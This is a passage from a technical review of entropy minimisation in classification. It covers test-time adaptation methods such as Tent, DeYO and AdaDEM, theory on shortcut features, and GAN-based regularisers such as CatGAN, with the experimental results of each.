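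Even an untrained network can produce such a task. Labels output by a network with random weights had an agreement score of about 0.85. Different random networks gave similar labels, with an average overlap of 68%, so common network designs are somewhat biased towards certain labellings before training.

In the most informative experiment, Atanov and colleagues trained a network only on images for which a real task and a discovered one gave the same label, so the network could learn either task. They then tested it on images for which the labels differed. If it had learned the real task, its accuracy on that task would have stayed high.

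| Dataset and task | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, competing task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 59% | 29% |

The result on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, is below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced two-way task. The network had mostly learned the competing task. For both CelebA and ImageNet, the competing labels came from an untrained network. In tests on pairs of tasks, the network tended to learn whichever had the higher agreement score, but it learned neither if the scores were close.

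These networks were trained on labels, so the experiments do not show which classes the same networks would form by maximising mutual information. The competition between tasks is still closely analogous, because different tasks all reach the maximum and an unsupervised classifier has no labels to favour the real one. If it has the same biases, it will tend to learn the task that is easiest for its design, which may be sorting by colour or background.

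Preferences also differ between network designs. Across the real CIFAR-10 tasks, the agreement scores of ResNet-18 and a plain fully connected network had a correlation of 0.8. This fell to 0.17 when Atanov and colleagues included the tasks they had found with ResNet-18. The choice of network therefore influences which classes it finds, although the user cannot easily tell in advance which ones. The search takes a lot of computation and may miss tasks, so the 32 it found are a lower limit on the total.

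Atanov and colleagues changed which tasks the search found by giving the proposing network features from SimCLR instead of raw pixels. SimCLR is a network trained without labels to produce similar features for a picture and its altered copies, including recoloured ones. With these features, the search found more tasks that resembled the real classes, such as vehicles against varied backgrounds. They note that this works only if the alterations suit the purpose. For example, features trained to ignore rotation are unsuitable for finding classes that depend on the viewing angle.

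## Entropy minimisation on a classifier that is already trained

Much of the recent work on entropy minimisation starts from a classifier that has already learned the intended classes from labels. Its accuracy drops on inputs unlike its training data, such as photographs taken in snow or with a faulty sensor. These new inputs have no labels, but the classifier can continue to learn from them by self-training. Test-time adaptation is a stricter version, in which the classifier has to adjust while it is in use and without its original training data.

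### Tent

The standard method of test-time adaptation is Tent, short for "test entropy". Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, minimise the conditional entropy of the predictions on the new images and use no other objective. Their networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract the mean from each feature and divide by the standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. For each batch of new images, Tent does the following:

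1. It replaces the means and standard deviations from the training data with those of the new batch.
2. It predicts a class for every image in the batch.
3. It computes the gradient of the average entropy and updates the scales and shifts, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters. The update affects only later batches.

The rest of the network stays fixed because its parameters are the only remaining record of the training data. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the network never did better than it did without adaptation.

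They chose entropy because, on corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often right and heavier corruption raised the entropy. The table shows error rates at the highest severity for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are copies of the CIFAR test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption spanning noise, blur, weather and digital damage. In the last row, the network was trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits.

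| New data | No adaptation | New means and deviations only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On the corrupted photographs, most of the improvement came from the new means and standard deviations, which are calculated without using entropy. Entropy minimisation then reduced the error by a further three to five percentage points. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet photographs, it reduced the error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

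Tent did not help with every kind of shift. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers without Tent and 79.8% with it. Tent also brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared Tent with two other methods on CIFAR-10-C. Tent had the largest average benefit, mostly on the noisiest images, but its effect on a batch depended on the type and severity of the corruption and on the batch size.

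*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) attributes such failures to entropy measuring only confidence. Two classifiers that are equally confident but label some images differently have the same entropy, so which one training reaches depends on the starting classifier and the path training takes.

### When a shortcut feature loses its weight

In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) analysed a case in which minimising entropy from a trained classifier leads to the right classifier. Their inputs have two parts. The signal x₁ determines the class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut x₂ is correlated with the class in the labelled data, but in the new data it is Gaussian noise, independent of the class and the signal.

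The classifier is linear, with the score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training on the labelled data leaves some weight on the shortcut. Chen and colleagues then minimise the average of exp(−|score|) on the new data, a function that is easier to analyse than entropy and shrinks at the same rate for confident predictions. After each step they rescale the weights to length 1, because larger weights alone would lower the loss. They prove that this procedure is equivalent to training on pseudo-labels that are updated at every step.

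Surprisingly, w₂ can shrink even though nothing in this loss penalises it. The signal contributes m = w₁·x₁ to the score. The shortcut adds noise to m, with a standard deviation σ that grows with w₂. The table gives the average loss per example without this noise and with σ = 0.5.

| Signal part m | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 | −0.301 |
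| 1 | 0.368 | 0.408 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | +0.007 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | +0.0003 |

Away from zero, the loss curve is convex, so noise raises the average loss, and training reduces w₂, which shrinks the noise. If the signal leaves an example exactly on the boundary, noise in either direction makes the prediction more confident, and training increases w₂. One example on the boundary has as much influence as about seven examples at m = 1, 45 at m = 3 or 900 at m = 6.

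Chen and colleagues give two counterexamples in which the shortcut's weight grows. In the first, the classifier ignores the signal, so m is zero for every example. This is unlikely in practice, because such a classifier would do no better than guessing on the new data. The second is harder to rule out, because the classifier is correct and extremely confident on most examples and only a few are on the boundary. Suppose 99% of the examples are at m = 6 or −6 and 1% are at zero. Without the shortcut, the classifier would be right 99.5% of the time, with an average loss of only 0.012. Adding the noise would still lower the loss.

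Their main theorem excludes both cases with two conditions:

- **Separation.** The signal forms clusters that have a single hump in every direction, neither too wide nor too narrow. Some classifier that uses only the signal must also have a small loss, and the limit is stricter if one of the clusters is rare. Smooth humps guarantee that there are examples of intermediate confidence, which do most to shrink w₂.
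- **A decent start.** The starting classifier must also have a small loss on the new data. The length of w₁ must be at least one half, and the variance σ² must be below a small constant, which is at most 0.03 with the value that Chen and colleagues suggest.

Under these conditions, the length of w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled examples must grow as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. The theorem bounds the weight on the shortcut but not the final accuracy. Chen and colleagues also prove that training reaches the best possible classifier if the signal is one-dimensional and Gaussian within each class and the starting error on the new data is below a threshold.

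The experiments to test the theory used artificial points, handwritten digits coloured to match their class, and CelebA faces. The task for the faces was to predict gender, and in the labelled photographs all the men were blond and none of the women were.

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian points, four features | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
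| CelebA faces | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, colour matches in 95% of cases | 82% | 91% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, colour matches in 97% of cases | 72% | 67% |

For the Gaussian points, the weights on the two shortcut features went from 0.33 to zero. The variance σ² started at about 0.22, seven times what the theorem allows, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues also checked the mechanism on two classes of digits by recolouring each test digit 1,000 times. For 9,251 of 10,000 digits, the average logit kept its sign and grew, while the logit's spread across colours shrank.

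The last row shows that the limit can be sharp. Raising the share of digits with a matching colour from 95% to 97% turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. The classifier in that row was 98% accurate on held-out digits from the labelled collection, so a user without labels for the new data would have had no warning of the loss.

The CelebA result is weaker evidence for entropy minimisation alone, because Chen and colleagues kept training on the labelled photographs at the same time, which is not possible in test-time adaptation.

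### Tighter clusters, then lower accuracy

In this theory only the weights on fixed features change, whereas Tent changes the features and can keep adapting for as long as new images arrive. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used Tent to adapt ResNet-50, an image network, for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the turning point depended on the data.

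To find out why, they followed the embeddings, the lists of features that the network computes for each image before its final layer. They restricted the analysis to 16 classes, ran k-means with 16 clusters and measured two things:

- The silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.
- The shift distance. They paired each cluster centre with the average embedding of one class of clean ImageNet photographs, using the Hungarian algorithm, and averaged the distances.

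The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both in the first phase, while accuracy was rising, and in the second, while it was falling. The shift distance hardly changed in the first phase and grew in the second. Larger gains in the silhouette score went with larger gains in accuracy in the first phase (a correlation of 0.70), and larger increases in the shift distance went with larger losses in accuracy in the second (−0.79).

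Entropy minimisation therefore tightens the clusters throughout, but this helps only while they stay near the positions the final layer learned for each class. A user monitoring the silhouette score would have seen it improve while the classifier got worse. They could have detected the problem from the shift distance, but computing it requires the original classes' embeddings, which are usually unavailable during test-time adaptation.

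As a substitute, Press and colleagues count how many of 1,000 images change their predicted class during adaptation, giving more weight to images whose first prediction was confident. Many changes indicate that the images were poorly clustered initially and that accuracy is low. They convert the count into an estimate of the classifier's accuracy before adaptation, using a curve fitted on a few labelled datasets. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. On the worst dataset, they were off by 21.6 points.

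Another of their experiments casts doubt on the usual explanation of Tent, that confident predictions are mostly right and so make good labels. They removed every adaptation image that the network had initially classified correctly. These made up 45% of the images and had lower entropy than the rest. Adapting on the remaining images still raised accuracy on separate images by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when nothing was removed. When they removed every image whose true class was among the network's ten most likely, the gain was still 7.88 points.

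This is consistent with the requirement of a decent start, because every version of the experiment used the same network, and it still classified almost half of such images correctly. Its features already separated many of the classes, and pulling similar images together can use that structure even when individual predictions are wrong.

Tightening the clusters does harm when they do not match the classes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* finds that a shift in medical images can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong groups. Entropy minimisation is still widely used despite this problem. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as the foundation of most methods for data that keep changing, usually in combination with other terms.

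### Confident predictions that rest on the background

Several later methods try to make Tent safer by updating only on images with low entropy. This fails if the network is confident because of a shortcut feature. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background in training. Of the four combinations of bird type and background, the paper examined the one where the network did worst, and found that the quarter of its images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions showed that correct predictions depended mainly on the bird and wrong predictions more on the background.

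A short calculation explains how a confident example can do harm. Suppose a linear classifier has weights θ, an image has features v, and its predicted class ŷ is +1 or −1. A step that lowers the image's entropy moves θ in the direction ŷv, because it strengthens the existing prediction. Write d for the average features of the true class +1 minus those of the true class −1. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is θ·d, so the step changes the gap by a positive multiple of

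ŷ v·d

If this is negative, the step brings the two classes closer together, and the image is harmful.

Take one feature for shape and one for background, both with a weight of 2. Suppose that in the new data class +1 has more of the shape feature but less of the background feature, with d = (0.4, −0.6). Two images, both with ŷ = +1, show the difference:

| Image | Shape | Background | Logit | Entropy | ŷ v·d |
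|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, faint background | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.29 | +0.18 |
| Faint bird, strong background | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.29 | −0.42 |

The two images have the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. The paper's method, DeYO (Destroy Your Object), also cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but keeps local colour and texture, so a large fall means that the prediction depended on shape. DeYO updates only on images with both low entropy and a large fall, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and a larger fall.

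The table shows the accuracy on Waterbirds and on digits with misleading colours, both overall and in the worst group.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

Tent barely changed average accuracy on Waterbirds, but it lowered the worst group's accuracy by almost 11 points. The four other existing methods in the comparison also lowered the worst group's accuracy on both datasets. Chen and colleagues' CelebA classifier improved from a starting accuracy of 81%, and the unadapted network's average on Waterbirds was slightly higher than that, so average starting accuracy is a poor guide to whether entropy minimisation will help.

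DeYO succeeds here because its designers knew that shape was the intended feature. Someone who wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat would need the opposite test. On ImageNet-C, whose images are corrupted, DeYO was only slightly more accurate than EATA, an earlier method that selects images by entropy (48.6% compared with 47.8%). It was also unstable when the classes arrived in an unbalanced order and the images were foggy, with an accuracy of 39.7% and a standard deviation of 27.4 points between runs.

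Low entropy can also be misleading without a planted shortcut. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested an entropy threshold on PACS, a dataset that mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The threshold selected 28% of the test images, but only 15% were correctly predicted. Even if the 15% is a share of all the test images, rather than of the selected ones, almost half of the selected images were misclassified.

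### Splitting the entropy in two

AdaDEM, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, changes the objective instead of filtering the images. It starts from an identity. Since ln pₖ equals the score sₖ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, the entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σₖ pₖ sₖ + ln Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Minimising the first part raises the scores of the likely classes. Minimising the second lowers every score in proportion to its probability. The pushes on the score of class k are

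first part: pₖ (sₖ + 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ sⱼ)

second part: −pₖ

For a prediction with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they work out as follows:

| Class | Probability | Push from the first part | Push from the second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | +0.948 | −0.665 | +0.283 |
| 2 | 0.245 | +0.104 | −0.245 | −0.141 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −0.052 | −0.090 | −0.142 |

As the probability of the top class approaches 1, its two pushes approach +1 and −1 and cancel, so confident examples have less and less influence. Ma and colleagues call this reward collapse. They call the drift towards dominant classes easy-class bias, and observed it after adapting a network to noisy ImageNet photographs. The network's predictions were spread unevenly over the classes, although every class had the same number of photographs.

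AdaDEM corrects each fault separately. Against reward collapse, it divides the loss for each image by δ, the sum of the absolute pushes from the first part. Against easy-class bias, it replaces the probabilities in the second part with a running average. For each class k, it keeps the average prediction p̄ₖ over images whose most likely class was k. The average starts with equal probabilities, and each new batch that contains such images contributes a tenth of the updated value. The loss for an image with top class k is then

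−(1/δ) Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄ₖⱼ) sⱼ

where the gradient treats δ and p̄ₖ as constants. In the example, δ is 1.104, and the push on class 1 at the start of adaptation is (0.948 − 0.333)/1.104 = 0.557, about twice the ordinary push. A completely certain prediction, which would normally have no influence, gets a push of 0.667. If the network has made many confident predictions of class 1 and its average has reached 0.95, the same prediction gets a push of only 0.05. A class that the network seldom predicts keeps a low average, so its images get a strong push when they do appear.

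Ma and colleagues tested each correction on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with ResNet-50 and with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Objective | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Tent | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| First part of the entropy only | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Tent with the division by δ | 43.7% | 54.0% |
| Tent with the running average | 44.4% | 58.1% |
| Both corrections (AdaDEM) | 44.8% | 61.5% |

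The running average helped more than the division on both networks, which suggests that easy-class bias was the bigger problem. Dropping the second part made the vision transformer worse, so the restraint it provides is useful. AdaDEM also beat a version of entropy minimisation whose two settings Ma and colleagues tuned with the labels of about a fifth of the test images, but the tuned version did slightly better when the type of corruption kept changing.

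AdaDEM's benefit was smaller for methods that already choose their images carefully. Adding it to EATA raised the accuracy of the vision transformer from 62.2% to 65.3%, but adding it to DeYO left accuracy at 62.6%. In semi-supervised learning, AdaDEM raised the accuracy of plain entropy minimisation by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.2 points on satellite images, but accuracy was still well below FreeMatch's.

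There is disagreement about how much influence confident predictions should have. *SPeaR* (2026) takes the opposite approach to AdaDEM and skips the entropy update when a batch's average entropy is already low, on the grounds that further minimisation would correct little but keep moving the adapted parameters. The average gain from skipping was small, and SPeaR adapts a much smaller set of parameters, for which repeated updates may be riskier.

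Trusting confident predictions, as AdaDEM does, may be reasonable for noise and blur, which dominate Ma and colleagues' test-time benchmarks. But none of those benchmarks measures reliance on a shortcut feature. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident predictions were the least accurate, and giving them more influence would probably increase the classifier's weight on the background.

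## Regularising with an adversarial generator

The methods of the last section start from a classifier that has learned the intended classes from labels. Without such a classifier, a method needs another way to rule out the spurious classes. RIM's penalty on the weights does this poorly for deep networks, because it limits the size of the weights but not which features they use. In 2015 Springenberg replaced the penalty with a second network that generates artificial examples, and trained the classifier to be uncertain about them.

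### Generative adversarial networks

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example G(z), such as a picture. The discriminator returns the probability D(x) that an example x comes from the dataset and not from the generator. Training looks for

min over G, max over D: average of ln D(x) over real examples + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

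Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. One step makes the discriminator better at telling real examples from generated ones, and the next changes the generator so that the discriminator assigns generated examples a higher probability of being real. If this works, the generated examples end up distributed like the data.

A GAN's discriminator does not sort data into classes. Looking for classes in its features after training may not work because, as Springenberg points out, those features only need to capture whatever the generator currently gets wrong, which may be noise.

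### CatGAN's two objectives

His method, the categorical GAN or CatGAN, replaces the discriminator with a softmax classifier over K classes. The classifier has no output for "real" or "generated". It separates the two by how certain it is, and it should

- be certain about the class of each real example,
- be uncertain about the class of each generated example, and
- use all K classes equally often on the real examples.

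The generator should produce examples that

- the classifier assigns to a class with certainty, and
- are spread equally over the K classes.

Each requirement becomes an entropy. The classifier maximises

L_D = label entropy of real examples − conditional entropy of real examples + conditional entropy of generated examples

and the generator minimises

L_G = −label entropy of generated examples + conditional entropy of generated examples

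The first two terms of L_D are the mutual information between the real examples and their predicted classes. L_G is the negative of the mutual information between the generated examples and their predicted classes. The discriminator is trained to increase the conditional entropy of the predicted classes given the generated examples, and the generator is trained to decrease it.

The classifier that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 on each of the eight pictures has a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If it gives every generated picture (0.5, 0.5), L_D is 0.368 + 0.693 = 1.061 and L_G is 0. If the generator then improves until half of its pictures get (0.9, 0.1) and half get (0.1, 0.9), L_D falls to 0.368 + 0.325 = 0.693 and L_G falls to −0.368.

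Real examples do not appear in L_G at all. The generator receives information about the data only through the classifier.

### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 real examples at random, and generate 100 artificial ones from fresh random numbers.
2. Compute the classifier's predictions and estimate every entropy from these examples.
3. Take one gradient step that raises L_D by changing the classifier.
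4. Take one gradient step that lowers L_G by changing the generator.

The label entropy in step 2 depends on the average prediction over the whole dataset, but Springenberg estimates it from the batch of 100. Even a perfectly balanced and certain classifier will not put exactly equal numbers of a random batch in each class, so the estimate falls short of ln K by about (K − 1)/200 nats, which is 0.045 for ten classes and 0.095 for 20. With 1,000 classes the estimate would be far too low, since 100 certain predictions cover at most 100 classes. Springenberg considers the batch estimate reasonable for up to ten classes, although his unsupervised experiments on digits used 20. Hu and colleagues later also estimated the label entropy from batches.

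CatGAN also adds Gaussian noise to the classifier's hidden layers during training. To keep the logarithms numerically stable, Springenberg replaces the entropy of each prediction with the cross-entropy between the prediction without noise and the prediction with it. This cross-entropy equals the entropy plus the KL divergence between the two predictions, so it also penalises predictions that change when noise is added, which gives CatGAN a second regulariser that doesn't depend on the generator.

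If some examples have labels, L_D also includes the cross-entropy between the predictions and the labels. The published formula adds this term but should subtract it, because training maximises L_D. On handwritten digits the classifier soon fits the few labels, which Springenberg describes as serving mostly to initialise the classes.

### RIM with a changing penalty

Springenberg also derives CatGAN from RIM by changing the penalty that RIM subtracts from the mutual information. If R is the penalty and γ its weight, setting γ = 1 and

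R = −(average entropy of the predictions on generated examples)

gives L_D exactly. The penalty is highest, at zero, when the classifier is certain about every generated example, and lowest, at −ln K, when it is completely undecided about all of them.

The L2 penalty depends only on the classifier's weights. CatGAN's penalty also depends on the generator, which keeps learning to produce examples that the current classifier is certain about. The same classifier may therefore have a low penalty now and a high one a thousand training steps later. This is why Springenberg calls the generator "an adaptive regularization mechanism".

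### How generated examples move the boundary

With two classes, the earlier formulas for the push on a logit show what the generator contributes. If the classes are balanced, a real example pushes its logit a away from zero with strength a · p(1 − p). A generated example in the same place pushes it back towards zero with the same strength. Where the density of real examples is f_real and the density of generated ones is f_gen, the net push on the logit is

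(f_real − f_gen) · a · p(1 − p)

The classifier becomes more certain where real examples outnumber generated ones, and less certain where the reverse is true. A network's logit varies continuously with its input, so it must cross zero somewhere between two classes. If the generator puts examples in the gaps between groups of real examples, the classifier's loss is lowest when the logit crosses zero in one of those gaps.

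This argument holds only if the network cannot change its prediction abruptly. If the classifier is arbitrarily flexible, every balanced division of the data still reaches the same maximum, as it does under plain mutual information.

The argument also applies equally to gaps that aren't meaningful. Sorting the eight pictures by speckle leaves a gap between the clean and heavily speckled ones, and generated examples can fill it just as well. Training against the generator does encourage the classifier to learn what real digits look like, because it has to be less certain about bad imitations. But its certainty could depend on a digit's shape while its choice of class depends on the speckle.

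### Circles and digits

Springenberg first compared CatGAN with k-means and RIM on three artificial two-dimensional datasets: three round blobs, two interlocking crescents, and two concentric circles. The RIM baseline used the same kind of neural network as CatGAN, with three hidden layers of 100 units. All three methods found the blobs, but only CatGAN separated the crescents and the circles. RIM divided the circles into two equal classes that ignored the gap between the rings, and adding an L2 penalty or Gaussian noise did not improve the result.

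Springenberg attributes the success to the classifier having to place its boundaries where it can easily detect an imperfect generator, which "seems to coincide" with the correct grouping. The result shows that the generator can give a deep network a preference for boundaries in the gaps between groups of points, which the L2 penalty does not. It is little evidence that a generator is necessary, because other methods also solve these datasets. Springenberg notes that spectral clustering and DBSCAN, which groups points connected through dense regions, solve them, and the earlier comparison on concentric rings showed that kernel RIM solves the circles.

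The main test was on MNIST. The fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, unlike a convolutional network. The table shows the test error with 100 labels. In the unsupervised row, the labels were used only to match 20 clusters to digits (half-shot matching).

| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, then a classifier on its features | 28.71% | 15.43% |
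| RIM with a neural network | 16.19% | 10.75% |
| CatGAN, unsupervised | 9.7% | 4.27% |
| CatGAN, semi-supervised | 1.91% | 1.39% |

The RIM row is CatGAN with only the generator removed, so comparing the two is a fair test of the generator. The gap in error between them is far larger than the variation between sets of labels, which was 3.45 points for RIM and 0.1 for CatGAN with fully connected networks. With 1,000 labels, RIM still had an error of 10.41%, and CatGAN had 1.73%. With every label, the convolutional versions were almost equal, at 0.53% for RIM and 0.48% for CatGAN.

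RIM may have been a weak baseline. In the same table, a small convolutional network trained on 100 labelled digits and no unlabelled data has an error of 6.43%, while RIM with a convolutional network has an error of 10.75%. Either maximising mutual information on the unlabelled digits increased the error, as spurious classes would, or Springenberg's RIM baseline was poorly tuned.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, CatGAN's error was 19.58%, compared with 20.09% for a version of the Ladder network, its strongest competitor on MNIST. The paper reports no unsupervised result for CIFAR-10, where colour and background give a classifier more shortcuts than in MNIST.

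### What the digit results leave untested

Springenberg proposed CatGAN because RIM and similar methods tend to form spurious classes, such as the noise classes he saw in MNIST. His experiments do not measure whether CatGAN forms fewer of them. The unsupervised comparison omits RIM, so it is unknown how RIM would do with 20 clusters and no labels in training. He also does not count the noise classes with and without the generator.

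The error rates put a rough limit on the number of noise clusters. If the 20 clusters are equal in size, each holds 5% of the pictures. A cluster that follows a noise pattern unrelated to the digits gets about a tenth of its pictures right, so it adds about 4.5 points to the error. An error of 9.7% therefore allows at most two such clusters, and only if the other 18 are nearly perfect. The convolutional error of 4.27% is too low for even one of full size. If noise classes are common without a generator, the convolutional result suggests that something in CatGAN or in the convolutional network prevents them. Without a RIM row, we cannot tell which.

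The extra clusters also make the task easier. *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2016) trained a different kind of generative model on MNIST, and in one of its two settings the average error fell from 22.2% with 10 clusters to 14.9% with 16 and 7.2% with 30. Its best run with 10 clusters had an error of 12.7%, almost ten points below the average. The same paper lists CatGAN's 9.7% as a best run and gives no average for it, since Springenberg reports no spread for his unsupervised figures.

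### Why a bad generator can help

Later researchers used generators mainly for semi-supervised learning, and with a simpler design. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, gave the classifier an extra class, K + 1, for generated examples. The classifier maximises the sum of three averages:

- ln p(correct class | x, x is real) over the labelled examples
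- ln p(any of the K real classes | x) over the unlabelled examples
- ln p(class K + 1 | x) over the generated examples

"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" reports that the generator with the more realistic digits was less useful to the classifier. With minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare the examples in a batch, people could tell the generated digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, but the classifier did not improve at all. With feature matching, which trains the generator only to reproduce the average of the discriminator's internal features, the digits were visibly fake, but the classifier made only 93 errors on the 10,000 test digits after training with 100 labels.

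*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation in two steps. The first assumes a perfect generator, whose examples have exactly the same distribution as the data. The classifier then cannot tell real examples from generated ones, so its best option is to give class K + 1 a probability of one half everywhere. It can divide the other half among the K real classes in any way without affecting the second and third averages. Unlabelled data therefore add no information about the classes, and a classifier that generalises badly from its labels scores as well as one that generalises perfectly.

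The second step concerns a complement generator, which produces examples everywhere around the data except where the data are dense. Suppose the classifier gives every real example a positive score for at least one real class, and every generated example negative scores for all of them. (The score for class K + 1 is fixed at zero.) Suppose also that an unlabelled 3 gets its highest score, 1.0, for the class of 8s, and that a labelled 8 scores 2.0 for the same class. The scores are linear in the last layer's features, so the score for 8 stays between 1.0 and 2.0 along the straight line between the two examples in that feature space. But if 3s and 8s form separate groups there, the line crosses a gap that the generator has filled with examples whose score for 8 must be negative. This is a contradiction, so the classifier cannot put the 3 among the 8s.

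The proof assumes that there is a labelled example in the region of each class, that the generator covers all the gaps, and that the classifier has separated every real training example from every generated one. It does not carry over directly to unsupervised CatGAN, which has no labels and no extra class.

The first step does have a close parallel in CatGAN's objective. If the generated examples have the same distribution as the real ones, the two conditional entropies in L_D are equal and cancel. Only the label entropy is left, so a classifier that gives every example equal probabilities for all classes scores as well as one that separates the digits perfectly. Any benefit from the generator must therefore come from its mistakes, or from the period before it matches the data. Springenberg reports that the generator quickly learned to reproduce the artificial datasets, and counts this as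 an advantage.

Liu and Xiang (2020) show in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* that the first step's conclusion holds for any fixed generator, good or bad, if the classifier has unlimited flexibility. Such a classifier can always adjust its probability for class K + 1 to suit the generator without changing how it divides the rest among the real classes. The first step therefore cannot show that a perfect generator is worse than a bad one. Liu and Xiang also think that requiring a complement generator is excessive. In their version of the second step, a generated example at the right point between two groups is enough, and an ordinary, slightly imperfect generator can supply it.

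Their objection to the word "requires" is sound. But in both accounts the benefit comes from generated examples that lie outside the data, and the only disagreement is about how many the classifier needs. Labels are also important in both. In one of Liu and Xiang's tests, one class consisted of two separate discs of points, and only one disc had a labelled example. The classification of the other disc varied from one training run to the next. In unsupervised classification, no group has a labelled example, so any group's classification could vary in the same way.

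Dai's group built a generator to match the theory. It used feature matching to stay near the data, a term that made the generated examples more varied, and a penalty on examples in dense regions, as judged by a separate model of the image distribution. The density penalty is the most direct test of whether "bad" examples help. On MNIST it reduced the errors from 85.0 to 79.5 out of 10,000, which is within the run-to-run variation of about ten errors. On photographed house numbers it made almost no difference (4.25% and 4.19% error), because feature matching already produced unrealistic pictures there. The variety term mattered more, and one version of it cut the house-number error from 6.83% to 4.63%.

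Dai and colleagues also tried adding entropy minimisation on the unlabelled examples, which their theory recommends because it pushes the classifier to assign each real example clearly to one class. It helped on house numbers, but the number of errors on MNIST rose from 79.5 to 89.2 and the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.41% to 15.82%. They suggest that early in training, when the classifier is still unsure, the entropy term dominates and makes it confident in wrong predictions. This is the weakness of entropy minimisation described earlier, which neither the labels nor the generator removed.

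### Unstable training

Gradient descent is designed to find a low value of one function, but a GAN has two functions that conflict. Salimans and colleagues give a minimal example in which one network controls x and minimises xy, while the other controls y and minimises −xy. The solution is x = y = 0, but gradient steps circle around it instead of approaching it.

Springenberg reports that if the discriminator learns too quickly, the generator's loss flattens out and the generator stops learning. The generator may also produce only one kind of example, or jump between kinds. He found that normalisation layers, like those in the networks that Tent adapts, prevented the jumping.

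CatGAN's generator objective does not rule out a milder form of collapse. A generator that produces only K pictures, one for each class and each confidently classified, reaches the minimum of L_G, −ln K. The classifier then has to be uncertain about only those K pictures, so the regulariser has almost no effect until the generator starts producing others.

The objective also does not require the generated images to resemble recognisable objects. Salimans and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to judge image quality. Their Inception score is the exponential of the mutual information between generated images and the classes that a fixed, pretrained network predicts for them. The score agreed well with human judgement, but they had "less success" using such an objective for training. They warn that optimising the score directly produces adversarial examples, images that get confident predictions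 without showing the predicted object. Unlike the fixed network, CatGAN's classifier keeps learning, so it can correct for such images.

GANs have become more stable since then. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that training with their regularised loss converges if it starts close enough to a solution. A simple network trained this way beat StyleGAN2, an established image generator. Their result applies to GANs that separate real from generated images and does not cover a classifier trained on CatGAN's entropies.

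### How CatGAN fared later

In semi-supervised learning, designs with an extra class soon outperformed CatGAN. The table shows test errors for MNIST with 100 labels and CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CatGAN | 1.91% | 19.6% |
| Feature matching (Salimans and colleagues) | 0.93% | 18.6% |
| Bad generator (Dai and colleagues) | 0.80% | 14.4% |

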